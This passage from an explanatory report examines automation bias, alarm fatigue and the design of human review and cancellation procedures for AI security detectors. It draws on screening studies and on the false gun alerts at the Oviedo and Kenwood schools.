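The laboratory results are good evidence about the session itself, but weak evidence about a system that rarely makes mistakes. In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people caught far fewer failures of an automated monitor when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied, but only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. Airport screeners look at one image after another and receive two wrong alarms for every three correct ones. An operator who also answers the telephone and issues visitor badges, with software that has missed nothing for a year, is in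 much more danger of becoming complacent than those screeners are.

### What more automation does to the operator

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to find out how people's performance changes as a system takes over more of the work. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the results and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means the measured result always rose with more automation.

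| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked but made failures harder to handle. However, results varied widely across the eleven experiments. Four found no effect on awareness, and two found an improvement.

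The trade-off seemed strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second correlation is very strong but seems to rest on only two experiments. In the office building, software that finds the right ten seconds of video is safer because it only analyses information, while software that proposes "call police" is choosing an action. Onnasch and colleagues recommend that people who may have to take over keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

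Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace, where equipment and people interact in ways that nobody foresees. Their objection is strongest for places like a reactor control room. One person at an alarm desk does work much closer to the laboratory tasks, so the meta-analysis is a reasonable guide there, at least to the direction of the effects.

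Bainbridge (1983) had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people might cope badly after a breakdown. Writing mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not automate. If an AI agent closes every alarm caused by wind, cats and cleaners with valid cards, the operator is left with the alarms that are hardest to judge, such as a man with a ladder who says the landlord sent him. The operator also no longer gets easy alarms to learn from.

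Operators' skills and knowledge of the site also fade without practice. In plants under manual control, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who gets a single alarm from an otherwise automated building doesn't have that feel for current conditions and may have a minute to decide. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens, so having the operator watch the screens between alarms doesn't solve the problem. Making operators keep a log is no better, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

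Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. A landlord who buys an AI agent to save on operators probably hasn't budgeted for that training. Screeners at European airports, by comparison, must have at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, according to Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*.

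Bainbridge's argument included few measurements of how fast skills decline, but some have appeared since. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterward. Because the study compared two periods, other changes may have contributed to the decline. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the evidence as early but reports signs that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias.

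Newer models could make this harder to study and manage. An operator working with an agent that misjudges one scene in ten gets regular practice at disagreeing with it. If a better model misjudges one in a thousand, most operators will go months without seeing an error, and the first one may come with a fluent written explanation.

### How one operator can make opposite mistakes

An operator can ignore true alarms and also trust the system too much when there is no alarm, because alarms and their absence differ in how often they are correct. Researchers call acting on an alarm compliance and acting on the absence of one reliance.

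| | Follows the system too readily | Follows the system too seldom |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Accepts a wrong alarm | Ignores a true alarm, often from alarm fatigue |
| **No alarm** | Overlooks a threat that the system missed | Searches where there is nothing to find |

Most alarms from the landlord's equipment are false, so an operator learns to doubt them. The equipment also raises no alarm for 9,901 events a year, and only one of these involves a burglar. The operator therefore has good reason to ignore the cameras until an alarm comes and then to assume that the alarm is false.

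Chavaillaz and colleagues measured both habits in the same people. Their software searched X-ray images for guns and knives. About 75% of its alarms were correct, and it never missed a weapon. Certified screeners followed 76% of its alarms and 96% of its all-clears, while students without experience followed 58% and 88%. The screeners' behaviour closely matched the software's actual accuracy, but their trust ratings did not predict their behaviour. Only 12 screeners used the software, and half of the images contained a weapon, so the percentages would be different in a control room. Because the software never missed a weapon, the experiment also can't show whether the screeners would have noticed one that it missed.

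Lowering a detector's threshold makes operators doubt its alarms, because more of them are false. It also gives operators more reason to assume nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds, because the detector misses fewer events.

Operators also trust some devices in a control room more than others. On the same night, an operator might dismiss a door alarm because that door is always going off, and accept a wrong face match because the face recognition has never been wrong. A questionnaire about trust in "the system" would average these two levels of trust and would not reveal either problem.

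Operators are most likely to accept a wrong alarm when the system is usually right and the evidence is hard to judge. Experience only partly protects them. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists breast X-rays with an AI's suggested rating, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. The radiologists had to judge small differences in suspicion, which is much more like deciding whether somebody is loitering than recognising a complete bomb.

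Omission errors arise under different conditions. The system must have been dependable for a long time, and the operator must have other work to do or no reason to look. A device that fails unnoticed can also cause them, which is why Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

Reducing alarm fatigue can therefore make automation bias worse. Suppose the landlord buys a filter that removes 90 of the 100 false alarms and, by mistake, one of the 19 real ones. The operator now gets 28 alarms a year, of which 64% are real, and has good reason to take each one seriously. But the ten remaining false alarms are the ones the filter couldn't distinguish from real ones, so they probably look a lot like burglaries, and the operator is now more inclined to believe them. The real alarm that the filter removed never appears on the operator's screen.

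## Designing the check an operator makes before a response

An operator can stop a wrong response only if they have information that the software lacked or misjudged, and the time and authority to act on it. Otherwise the check only delays the response. A false alarm at a Florida school shows how a wrong alert can get past a trained reviewer.

### The clarinet in Oviedo

On 9 December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo went into a "Code Red" lockdown after ZeroEyes' gun detection software mistook a student's clarinet for a rifle. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that the student was wearing a military costume for a Christmas-themed dress-up day and, according to the police report, held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". An officer searched classrooms and found no gunman. Dispatchers then said the rifle might be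 a band instrument to the officer, who found the student in the band room, where students were hiding.

Accounts differ on whether a person confirmed the alert. The principal's letter to families mentioned only "an automated system". The OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the software "automatically triggered" the lockdown. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) reports that human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police.

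A person very probably did confirm the alert. ZeroEyes told the Post that trained employees review alerts before the company sends them, and its co-founder, Sam Alaimo, defended the decision to send this one: "That was better to dispatch [police] than not dispatch." The principal's letter is consistent with this, because software did make the first detection. It is unclear whether a staff member or an automated step started the lockdown after the alert arrived.

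Alaimo defended the company's alert, saying, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," and adding that school officials want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) reports that the superintendent told a parent the safety system had worked as intended. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union was more critical, arguing that a reviewer who hears from a computer that there is a gun, and that seconds may matter, will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon".

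Marlow and Alaimo describe much the same behaviour but disagree about whether it is good. The reviewer may have been paying full attention and applying the company's low threshold. Yet a second look changed the answer while the officer was still searching. The Washington Post reports that this was a closer look at the image the police had received, in which case the first reviewer might have needed only a few more seconds with it. WKMG instead reports a further review of the school's cameras, so the reviewer may have needed more video.

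### What to ask, and whom

A designer can write down the check before choosing any software. The table sets out the check for two alarms. The times are examples that a site would have to test.

| Part of the check | Forced side door at night | Gun alert at a school |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who or what opened the door? | What is the object, and what is the person doing with it? |
| Evidence | Video from 15 seconds before the opening, card records, corridor sensor | The enlarged frame, the seconds around it, nearby cameras, the school's calendar |
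| Time allowed | 60 seconds | 15 seconds, while the school's own officer heads for the corridor |
| Possible answers | Threat, harmless, can't tell | Gun, harmless, can't tell |
| Authority | The operator alone can close the alarm or call the police | The reviewer alone can refuse the lockdown |
| If nobody answers | The guard goes to the door and the supervisor gets a call | The alert goes to a second reviewer and to the school's officer |

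Asking the operator to name the object on camera is better than asking "Approve lockdown?", which mixes what the camera shows with how bad a mistake would be. Rules that the school wrote in advance can account for the harm a mistake would do. An answer of "can't tell" needs its own response, such as sending somebody to look. Otherwise the operator has to turn doubt into a yes or a no, and under a "fraction of a doubt" policy the answer will be yes.

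An operator's authority to refuse a response depends partly on what happens to them afterwards. If refusing requires a supervisor's agreement and approving does not, an unsure operator will approve. They are also likely to approve if missing a gun would end their career but nobody ever asks about a false lockdown. A refusal must reach everyone who has already started to respond.

The best person to ask may be somebody on site. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) reports that Omnilert lets schools review alerts themselves instead of using the company's staff. It also describes alerts in the Robinson district in Texas that were triggered by a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard rifle, which performers twirl in displays. Somebody who knew the day's events could have explained each of these quickly, and would have known about the costumes in Oviedo. But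 school staff have other work and may not be at a screen. A remote reviewer could identify the object while somebody at the school supplies the context.

### Should the operator see the video before the verdict?

Operators normally see the software's label and the video together. The system could instead show the video first, record the operator's answer and only then reveal the label. In Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment, labels shifted people's judgments without helping them tell faces apart, which is a reason to try this. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice about meals, including having them answer first. As a group, these methods led people to accept wrong advice less often than simply showing the advice with an explanation did, but people liked them less.

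No published study appears to have tested this order with security operators. It would be harder to arrange for them, because an operator who sees a clip only when the software has raised an alarm already knows the verdict. Mixing in clips that raised no alarm would hide the verdict but add work. The operator may also need help to find an object that is only 45 pixels across. A plain marker without the word "gun" could show where to look, but it could still draw attention away from a threat elsewhere. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends clearly instructing airport screeners to inspect the whole image after every explosives alarm, and the same instruction would suit camera operators.

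The check can also show the operator the evidence without a recommendation. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a long-term study of analysts in a working cybersecurity centre that recommended this approach. The analysts used language models mainly to make sense of alerts and seldom to make the final decision. The paper's own proposal, for submarine crews, has no results yet.

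If the software gives a recommendation, explaining it helps with only one of the operator's two problems. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from software. Everybody saw how the software compared the vehicles, and half also saw how it had calculated the scores, including which hazards it had taken into account.

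The extra detail made people faster and more accurate. When the software's information was reliable in only 65% of missions, people rejected more good advice unless they had the extra detail. But the detail did not stop them from accepting more bad advice when the information was reliable in 90% of missions, even though they had to judge whether the information was accurate and got feedback after every mission.

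Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check reliable advice less, so they may never use an explanation that would reveal an error. An operator whose gun detector has long been dependable could do the same. Checking would also be harder for the operator than for the study's participants, who could compare the software's numbers with those on a map. The operator would have nothing comparable for checking a written explanation of why a blurred object resembles a rifle.

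### A still image or the seconds around it

VOLT AI, another company that detects weapons on school cameras, has its reviewers watch a few seconds of video from before and after the moment that raised the alert, according to Igbonoba. Its chief executive describes the aim as a "quick, split-second decision". ZeroEyes says its alerts reach police and school security in as little as three to five seconds after detection, including the human review. In that best case, a reviewer could not have watched ten seconds of video.

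A video clip can show where an object came from and what the person does with it next. A clarinet may look like a rifle in one frame but nothing like one when the student lowers it to play. If a reviewer who sees only a still image approves 20 false alarms a year, and ten seconds of video would halve that number, then using video spares the school ten lockdowns a year but delays its response to every real gun by ten seconds.

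The school can avoid part of that delay by starting the harmless part of the response on the basis of the still image. Its officer could head for the corridor at once while the reviewer uses the clip to decide on the lockdown. The halving is an invented figure, so a buyer could ask the vendor to show its reviewers the same past alerts as stills and as clips, and to report how many they get wrong with each.

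### A score, a graded warning or a yes/no alarm

The evidence against graded warnings comes mainly from Zhou's subway experiment, which had only 18 participants and is therefore weak. Its details are still useful. Participants saw 100 X-ray images with each kind of alarm, had nine seconds for each image, and found forbidden items in 30% of them if they made no mistakes. For the group whose software was right 90% of the time, the messages should have been correct this often:

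| Message | Share of images with a forbidden item |
|---|---|
| Plain "danger" | 27 of 34 |
| Graded "danger" | 24 of 27 |
| Graded "warning" | 3 of 7 |
| Graded "possibly safe" | 2 of 9 |
| Graded "safe" | 1 of 57 |

This group's sensitivity (d′) was lower with the graded messages than with the plain ones, even though the graded messages contained more information. Putting more information on the screen therefore does not always improve the decision. A reviewer also has less to add as the detector improves. With plain alarms, people's d′ was about 70% higher than the software's when the software was right 70% of the time, but only 11% higher when it was right 90% of the time.

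Participants' preferences were a poor guide to safety. The group with the most accurate software gave its highest ratings to a third format, which hid every image the software judged safe. That format would have hidden 3 of every 30 forbidden items.

Leaving out all signs of doubt also has a drawback. In the earlier study of rare face mismatches, people who saw a decision without a similarity score were overconfident about difficult pairs. But operators tend to misread numerical scores, taking 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of a gun. A cautious design would use the score to rank alarms without showing it to the operator, and would state in words how often such alarms have been real at that site.

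### Who should have to give a reason?

Operators will probably choose an answer less often if they have to give a reason for it, because that takes more effort. If they have to explain only refusals, they will approve more responses to false alarms, and if they have to explain only approvals, an operator in a hurry may refuse a response to a real alarm. Requiring a reason for both keeps the effort equal but makes every check longer.

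In the earlier example, an operator who received 40 alarms an hour and worked on each for 45 seconds reached a decision an average of 90 seconds after the alarm arrived. If typing a reason adds 20 seconds of work to each alarm, that average rises to almost four minutes, because alarms also wait longer in the queue. If the operator instead selects a reason, which takes three seconds, the average rises to only about 103 seconds.

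Choosing a reason from a short list can also be more informative than typing one. An operator who has to choose between "handgun", "long gun", "instrument", "tool" and "can't tell" must at least form a view of the object, which typing "looks suspicious" does not require. A fuller explanation can wait until the response is under way. There is little direct evidence for any of this. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions about as often when the word "Verify" appeared beside them as when it did not, so operators could also start selecting a required reason without checking.

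### When the screener should not decide

In some countries, airport screeners decide whether the area that the explosives software has marked is harmless. In others, the screener doesn't make that decision, and every bag with an alarm goes automatically to a second search, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019).

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared both arrangements with screening without software, using screeners from two international airports. Automatic referral gave the best detection but caused slightly more false alarms, though the number was acceptable for an airport. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, so the software helped them only with bare explosives. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job find more of both.

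The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, which used bombs inside electronic devices, can be used to estimate how much referral could improve detection. Screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms. They also missed most of the bombs that the software had not marked, 60% when the devices were in trays and 82% when they were inside bags. The first two rows below follow from the study's results. The third assumes that every alarmed bag gets a second search and that screeners examine the other bags as before.

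| Arrangement | Bombs found, trays | Bombs found, bags | Harmless images leading to a search, trays | Harmless images leading to a search, bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener resolves the alarm | 54% | 39% | 9% | 4% |
| Software alone | 75% | 75% | 9% | 9% |
| Automatic referral, screener checks the rest | 85% | 80% | 17% | 12% |

Automatic referral, which removes the screener's discretion over alarms, would double the detection of bombs inside bags. Screeners would still have an important job. Huegli and colleagues want them to keep inspecting every image because current software misses some bombs. The estimated improvement is too high if screeners become less careful once they no longer have to judge alarms.

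Data from a real checkpoint support the same conclusion. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the decisions of more than 100 inspectors with those of a detection model on the same 33,819 bag images from a hub airport. An expert then judged which decisions were correct. The inspectors had caught 90% of the forbidden items, most of which were power banks, and the model caught 96%.

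If the inspectors could veto the model's alarms, only the 7,448 of 8,627 items (86%) that both had caught would be detected, fewer than either caught alone. The paper gives 96% for this arrangement, but that figure wrongly includes 840 items that the inspectors had let through. If all the model's alarms stand and inspectors check only the bags it cleared, the paper puts detection at 100%, with 42% of bags rejected, compared with 27% for the inspectors alone. The 100% is hard to believe because it requires that the inspectors and the model never missed the same item.

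Automatic referral works at airports because the second search does little harm and provides better information, which screeners often cannot get from the image. According to the US National Academies, the Transportation Security Administration was particularly interested in false alarms that persist because screeners lack what they need to resolve them. A better procedure at the screen might help a little. *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018) suggests that a fixed protocol for resolving alarms could improve detection with three-dimensional images.

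The equivalent rule for the office building is that a guard inspects every forced door, whatever the operator thinks of the video. At a school, the on-site officer would walk to the corridor after every gun alert. Sending armed police to every alert would not be equivalent, because their arrival is itself dangerous, so the reviewer should still be able to refuse to send them.

### What a second reviewer adds

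The school district's gun detector raised 9 true and 1,000 false alarms a year. Imagine that a reviewer passes on 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. About 8.6 true and 20 false alarms then reach the school, so the positive predictive value rises from 0.9% to 30%. The effect is easiest to follow in odds:

odds after the review = odds before × (share of true alarms passed ÷ share of false alarms passed)

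Here the reviewer multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. A second reviewer who is equally good and fully independent multiplies them by 47.5 again.

| Review | True alarms passed on a year | False alarms passed on a year | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| One reviewer | 8.6 | 20 | 30% |
| Two independent reviewers | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95% |
| The second copies the first half of the time | 8.3 | 10 | 45% |
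| The second always copies the first | 8.6 | 20 | 30% |

A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's answer and always agrees adds only a delay and a second signature. The software should hide the first answer until the second reviewer has responded, for gun alerts as well as face matches under the EU's two-person rule.

The second reviewer should have different evidence from the first, such as another camera or a telephone call to the school office, because two people looking at the same misleading picture can make the same mistake even when the first reviewer's answer is hidden from the second. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 false alarms look so much like guns that any reviewer would pass them on, as may have happened with the clarinet. The first reviewer still passes 20 false alarms, but the second removes only the other 10, and the positive predictive value rises only to about 45%.

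The 2% is also optimistic. In Huang and colleagues' study, inspectors agreed with 90% of the model's true alarms and 10% of its false ones. At those rates, one reviewer would raise the district's positive predictive value to only 8%, and two independent reviewers would raise it to 44%. A school can't simply adopt these rates, because power banks in X-ray images are very different from guns on video, but the rates do come from inspectors doing their ordinary work.

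Requiring two reviewers to agree also means that they miss some real guns. In the original example, the pair reject almost one in ten of them. The second reviewer overrules the first about 20 times a year, and in one of these cases roughly every two years, the object is a gun. Sending the school's officer to look each time this happens would catch that gun without 20 lockdowns a year.

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the effect of Alaimo's "fraction of a doubt". A single reviewer who wants to pass on 99% of the guns instead of 95%, without getting any better at recognising them, would have to let through about 8.5% of the false alarms (assuming the equal-width bell curves from earlier). The school would receive one more alert about a real gun every three years and about 65 more false alarms every year. ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons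 in three years, but the article gives no total for false alerts, so the actual trade-off can't be calculated from it. An extra 65 false alarms a year may be tolerable if each alert sends an officer down the corridor, but if each one starts a Code Red, the district would have an extra lockdown about every three school days.

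## Cancelling a response and making sure everyone knows

On 20 October 2025, safety staff took two minutes to cancel a false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police arrived 17 minutes later anyway and handcuffed a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, who had been eating a bag of chips. The school's principal had overlooked the cancellation, and the officers apparently didn't know about it.

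### How police came to a cancelled alert

The county's schools run Omnilert's gun detector on their existing cameras, and two groups of people review what it finds. Omnilert's monitoring staff look first and forward anything that seems to need attention. The district's safety office then cancels the alert or validates it and notifies the police. Principals and other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which gives this timeline:

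| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

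Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated what went wrong between 7:06 and 7:17. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened a link in the alert text, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that text only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that officers had already cleared the grounds.

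Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. One part of the department had therefore helped cancel the alert before another part sent officers. The inspector general also found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general couldn't verify this. It is therefore unclear whether the principal had learned that an alert on their phone was not a request to act.

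Allen told WMAR that officers got out of about eight cars, pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. Three friends were waiting with him for a ride home from football practice. According to Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, the students' later lawsuit alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four. It also alleges that one officer said after the search, "It's the Omnilert." If so, at least one officer knew by then that the report had come from a detector.

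### Did the system work as intended?

Omnilert and the district both said at the time that the technology had worked as intended, according to a news report reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also defended it that week. The software did work as intended, since its job is to find possible guns for people to check. But Omnilert's own reviewers had also seen the image and passed it on, and the defence doesn't cover what happened after 7:06. The district has since retrained its administrators and says it will adopt the inspector general's recommendations.

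The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026, and their claims remain allegations. Their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law say in *Omnilert* that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. The students want damages and a court order barring the district and the police from using such detectors until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

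*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint as accusing officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That accusation seems too broad, because the district did have a protocol, and it produced the right answer by 7:06. The narrower claim that the district had no adequate way to get a cancellation to the people who needed it fits the timeline much better.

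The parties also disagree about whether race played a role. All four students are Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses moving objects and does not consider a person's race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete, because a detector that ignores race could still make more mistakes with some skin tones in some lighting. Only comparing false alert rates between groups could show whether it does. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which cannot be determined by testing the software.

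### What "fewer than 1%" measures

The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) compares this with the inspector general's more specific findings. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the software's initial detections. Of the alerts it forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. So for every 10,000 detections, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

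An alert can be correct even if it doesn't need the police. Some of the forwarded alerts involved replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. If a student carries a realistic toy gun through a corridor, the detector should raise an alert and somebody should talk to the student, but nobody has to call the police.

A police response also doesn't prove that there was a gun. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched Parkville High School in the same district after another Omnilert alert. Staff moved students to a supervised area, and the officers found no weapon, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*. The entry gives no indication that the police missed a cancellation. The reviewers may instead have forwarded a false alarm.

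The 1% figure therefore isn't the detector's positive predictive value. To calculate that, the district would have to count how many alerts showed a real gun, a replica or something else. The figure does show how heavily the district relies on cancellation, because nearly all of the thousands of alerts it has received since 2023 had to end without a police response.

### Six rules, tested on the Kenwood timeline

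The alert and its cancellation reached the principal as separate messages, so the first rule is that each alert should have one current status. The text message could link to a single page that covers the video with "Cancelled at 7:06 p.m." as soon as the safety office cancels the alert, even if somebody has already opened the video and zoomed in. This would very probably have stopped the principal. The inspector general's advice that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, would partly achieve this. A screenshot would still show the old status, so the software should also print the alert's number, the time and "check status before acting" on the image.

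A cancellation should also go through every channel that carried the alert. Omnilert's product page *Communications & Automation Platform* lists texts, emails, voice calls, mobile apps, social media, signs, alarms and access control. If a cancellation reaches only the phones, a sign in the entrance hall could still display the instruction to hide. At Kenwood, this rule would have made no difference by itself, because the principal had received the cancellation and nobody had yet called the precinct when the safety office sent it. The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system. With such a log, a dispatcher who looked up the school at 7:17 could have found the cancelled alert.

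The third rule is to ask for an acknowledgement, because a record of sending a message doesn't prove that anyone read it. During the 2022 shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, the alert vendor's log recorded a lockdown alert one minute before the attacker entered. The system sent 91 high-priority notifications, 68 texts and 136 emails, but poor wi-fi hampered it, according to Good Morning America. At Kenwood, if the safety office had asked for an acknowledgement and received none, it would have had 11 minutes to telephone the principal.

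Acknowledgements become a burden when many people receive every alert. Suppose each recipient overlooks one cancellation in twenty, independently of the others. With 15 recipients, the chance that at least one person overlooks a given cancellation is 54%. With three recipients, it is 14%. This supports the inspector general's recommendation that the district review how many people receive alerts. The software could also limit its follow-up calls to people who have opened the alert, since they are the most likely to act on it.

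Alerts should expire after a set time without a new sighting, such as five minutes. Anyone who wanted to act on an expired alert would first have to check the live camera. The alert was 13 minutes old when the principal reported it, and the live camera would probably have shown four teenagers waiting for a ride. An expired alert must never be treated as an all-clear, because a person with a gun may have walked out of view. If nobody has reviewed an alert by the time it expires, it should go to another reviewer.

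The district already had a version of the fifth rule, that one person should have the authority to call the police about an alert. Its safety office had that authority, but the principal bypassed it. The rule works only if everyone knows it and somebody always answers the safety office's telephone, including after football practice. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the principal tried to reach safety staff before or after contacting the school's officer. The rule should apply only to calls that rely on an alert, because a teacher who personally sees a gun should call the police at once.

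A simpler way to enforce this rule would be to send principals nothing until the safety office has decided. At Kenwood, the principal would then have received no alert to pass on. However, principals would hear about a real gun up to two minutes later, and they couldn't tell the reviewers about a costume or a prop before the decision. A school that wants that local knowledge could make the principal a reviewer with a clear question to answer, instead of sending a copy "for awareness".

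Finally, somebody should call back before the officers arrive. In the roughly six minutes the officers took to reach Kenwood, the dispatcher could have called the safety office, which already knew the alert was false. If the call and the radio message to the officers each took a minute, the dispatcher could have started as late as 7:21. The Lawyers' Committee wants dispatchers to verify an alert's status before sending anyone, but calling while the officers are on their way would avoid a delay. If nobody answers, the officers should at least know that their information comes from an unconfirmed AI alert.

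The call-back is probably the most valuable of the six, because it would have worked even though the principal overlooked the cancellation and bypassed the safety office. It requires an agreement with the police, so a school cannot set it up just by changing its software settings.

These rules make it easier to stop a response, so a wrong cancellation becomes more dangerous. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that nobody override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. That is sensible when someone is only looking at the same image again, as the principal was. But if a second camera or a witness provides new evidence of a gun, waiting for the reviewers could lead to deaths. New evidence should therefore trigger a new alert, with its own number and review.

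### Stopping doors, announcements, drones and people

Cancelling an alert may not stop the actions it has already started. At the office building, the operator might mark the side door alarm "cleaner" while the stairwell stays locked and the guard keeps running. The designer needs to connect the cancellation to each action and decide whether it should send a stop, hold or undo command. Stop prevents further steps, hold keeps things as they are while somebody checks, and undo returns them to how they were.

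| Action | Stop | Hold | Undo | What nobody can take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking doors | No more doors lock | Locked doors stay locked against entry; people can still leave | Each door returns to its normal setting for that hour | Injuries; time that somebody spent shut out |
| Announcement | The message ends and does not repeat | The next message waits for approval | A correction plays over the same loudspeakers | What people heard and did because of it |
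| Drone | It ends its approach | It hovers or circles at a safe distance | It flies back and lands | The fright it caused; any footage already shared |
| Guards or police | Nobody else sets out | Those on their way wait nearby | They turn back and confirm it by radio | Anything they did after arriving |

Stopping is not always the safest command. A lockdown that stops halfway leaves some doors locked and others open, which could send people towards a real attacker, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. If the operator is unsure, holding is usually better than stopping or undoing, although a drone can hold only as long as its battery lasts.

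Cancelling one alarm should not release a lock that another alarm also triggered. Suppose alarms at the side door and the server room have both locked the stairwell. The operator identifies the person at the side door as a cleaner and cancels that alarm. If the software then unlocks the stairwell, it removes the protection against whoever is at the server room. The software should record every reason for a lock and release the lock only when no reason remains or a fire alarm overrides it.

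An announcement is harder to undo than a lock, because a correction has to reach everyone who heard the original. In January 2018, a Hawaii state employee sent the public a false warning of a missile attack, and Civil Beat (2018) reports that officials took 38 minutes to recall it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that they were unsure how to issue a false-alarm notice and twice contacted the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for help, although they didn't need its approval. By contrast, the DHS Office of Inspector General, which reviewed FEMA's role, notes that the national alert system FEMA runs was originally designed to let the president warn the country within ten minutes.

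Security Magazine reports that the inspector general recommended requiring vendors of alert software to include preview and cancel functions and to train the officials who use them. A building owner can cheaply do something similar by recording the correction in advance and putting its button beside the one that starts the warning. The operator who can start the warning should have the authority to correct it without asking anyone. The correction should also include instructions on what to do next, because a class behind a locked door won't know from "false alarm" alone whether it can come out.

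The landlord can order a guard to turn back, but can only tell the police that the reason for the call no longer exists. Officers may reasonably still want to check. Even then, the cancellation is useful, because they can arrive expecting students with a snack instead of a person with a gun. It can't undo the effects of a stop that has already happened. According to The Baltimore Banner, Allen was in therapy a month later and avoided the benches where the police had stopped him.

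### When staff approach the wrong person

Even a correct alert can lead to a wrong response if staff apply it to the wrong person. This reportedly happened on 27 January 2026 at a Sainsbury's supermarket in Elephant and Castle, London, which used Facewatch face recognition. Staff told a customer, Warren Rajah, to leave and took away his shopping. The Independent's *Sainsbury's slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender* reports that they had confused him with another man whom the system listed as an offender. An article on Newswav adds that the listed man was in the shop at the same time.

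Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated* reports that both companies blamed the staff. Both had an interest in defending the technology, and neither seems to have published the alert or the video. The listed man's presence would make their explanation plausible, but it is their own account rather than an independent finding.

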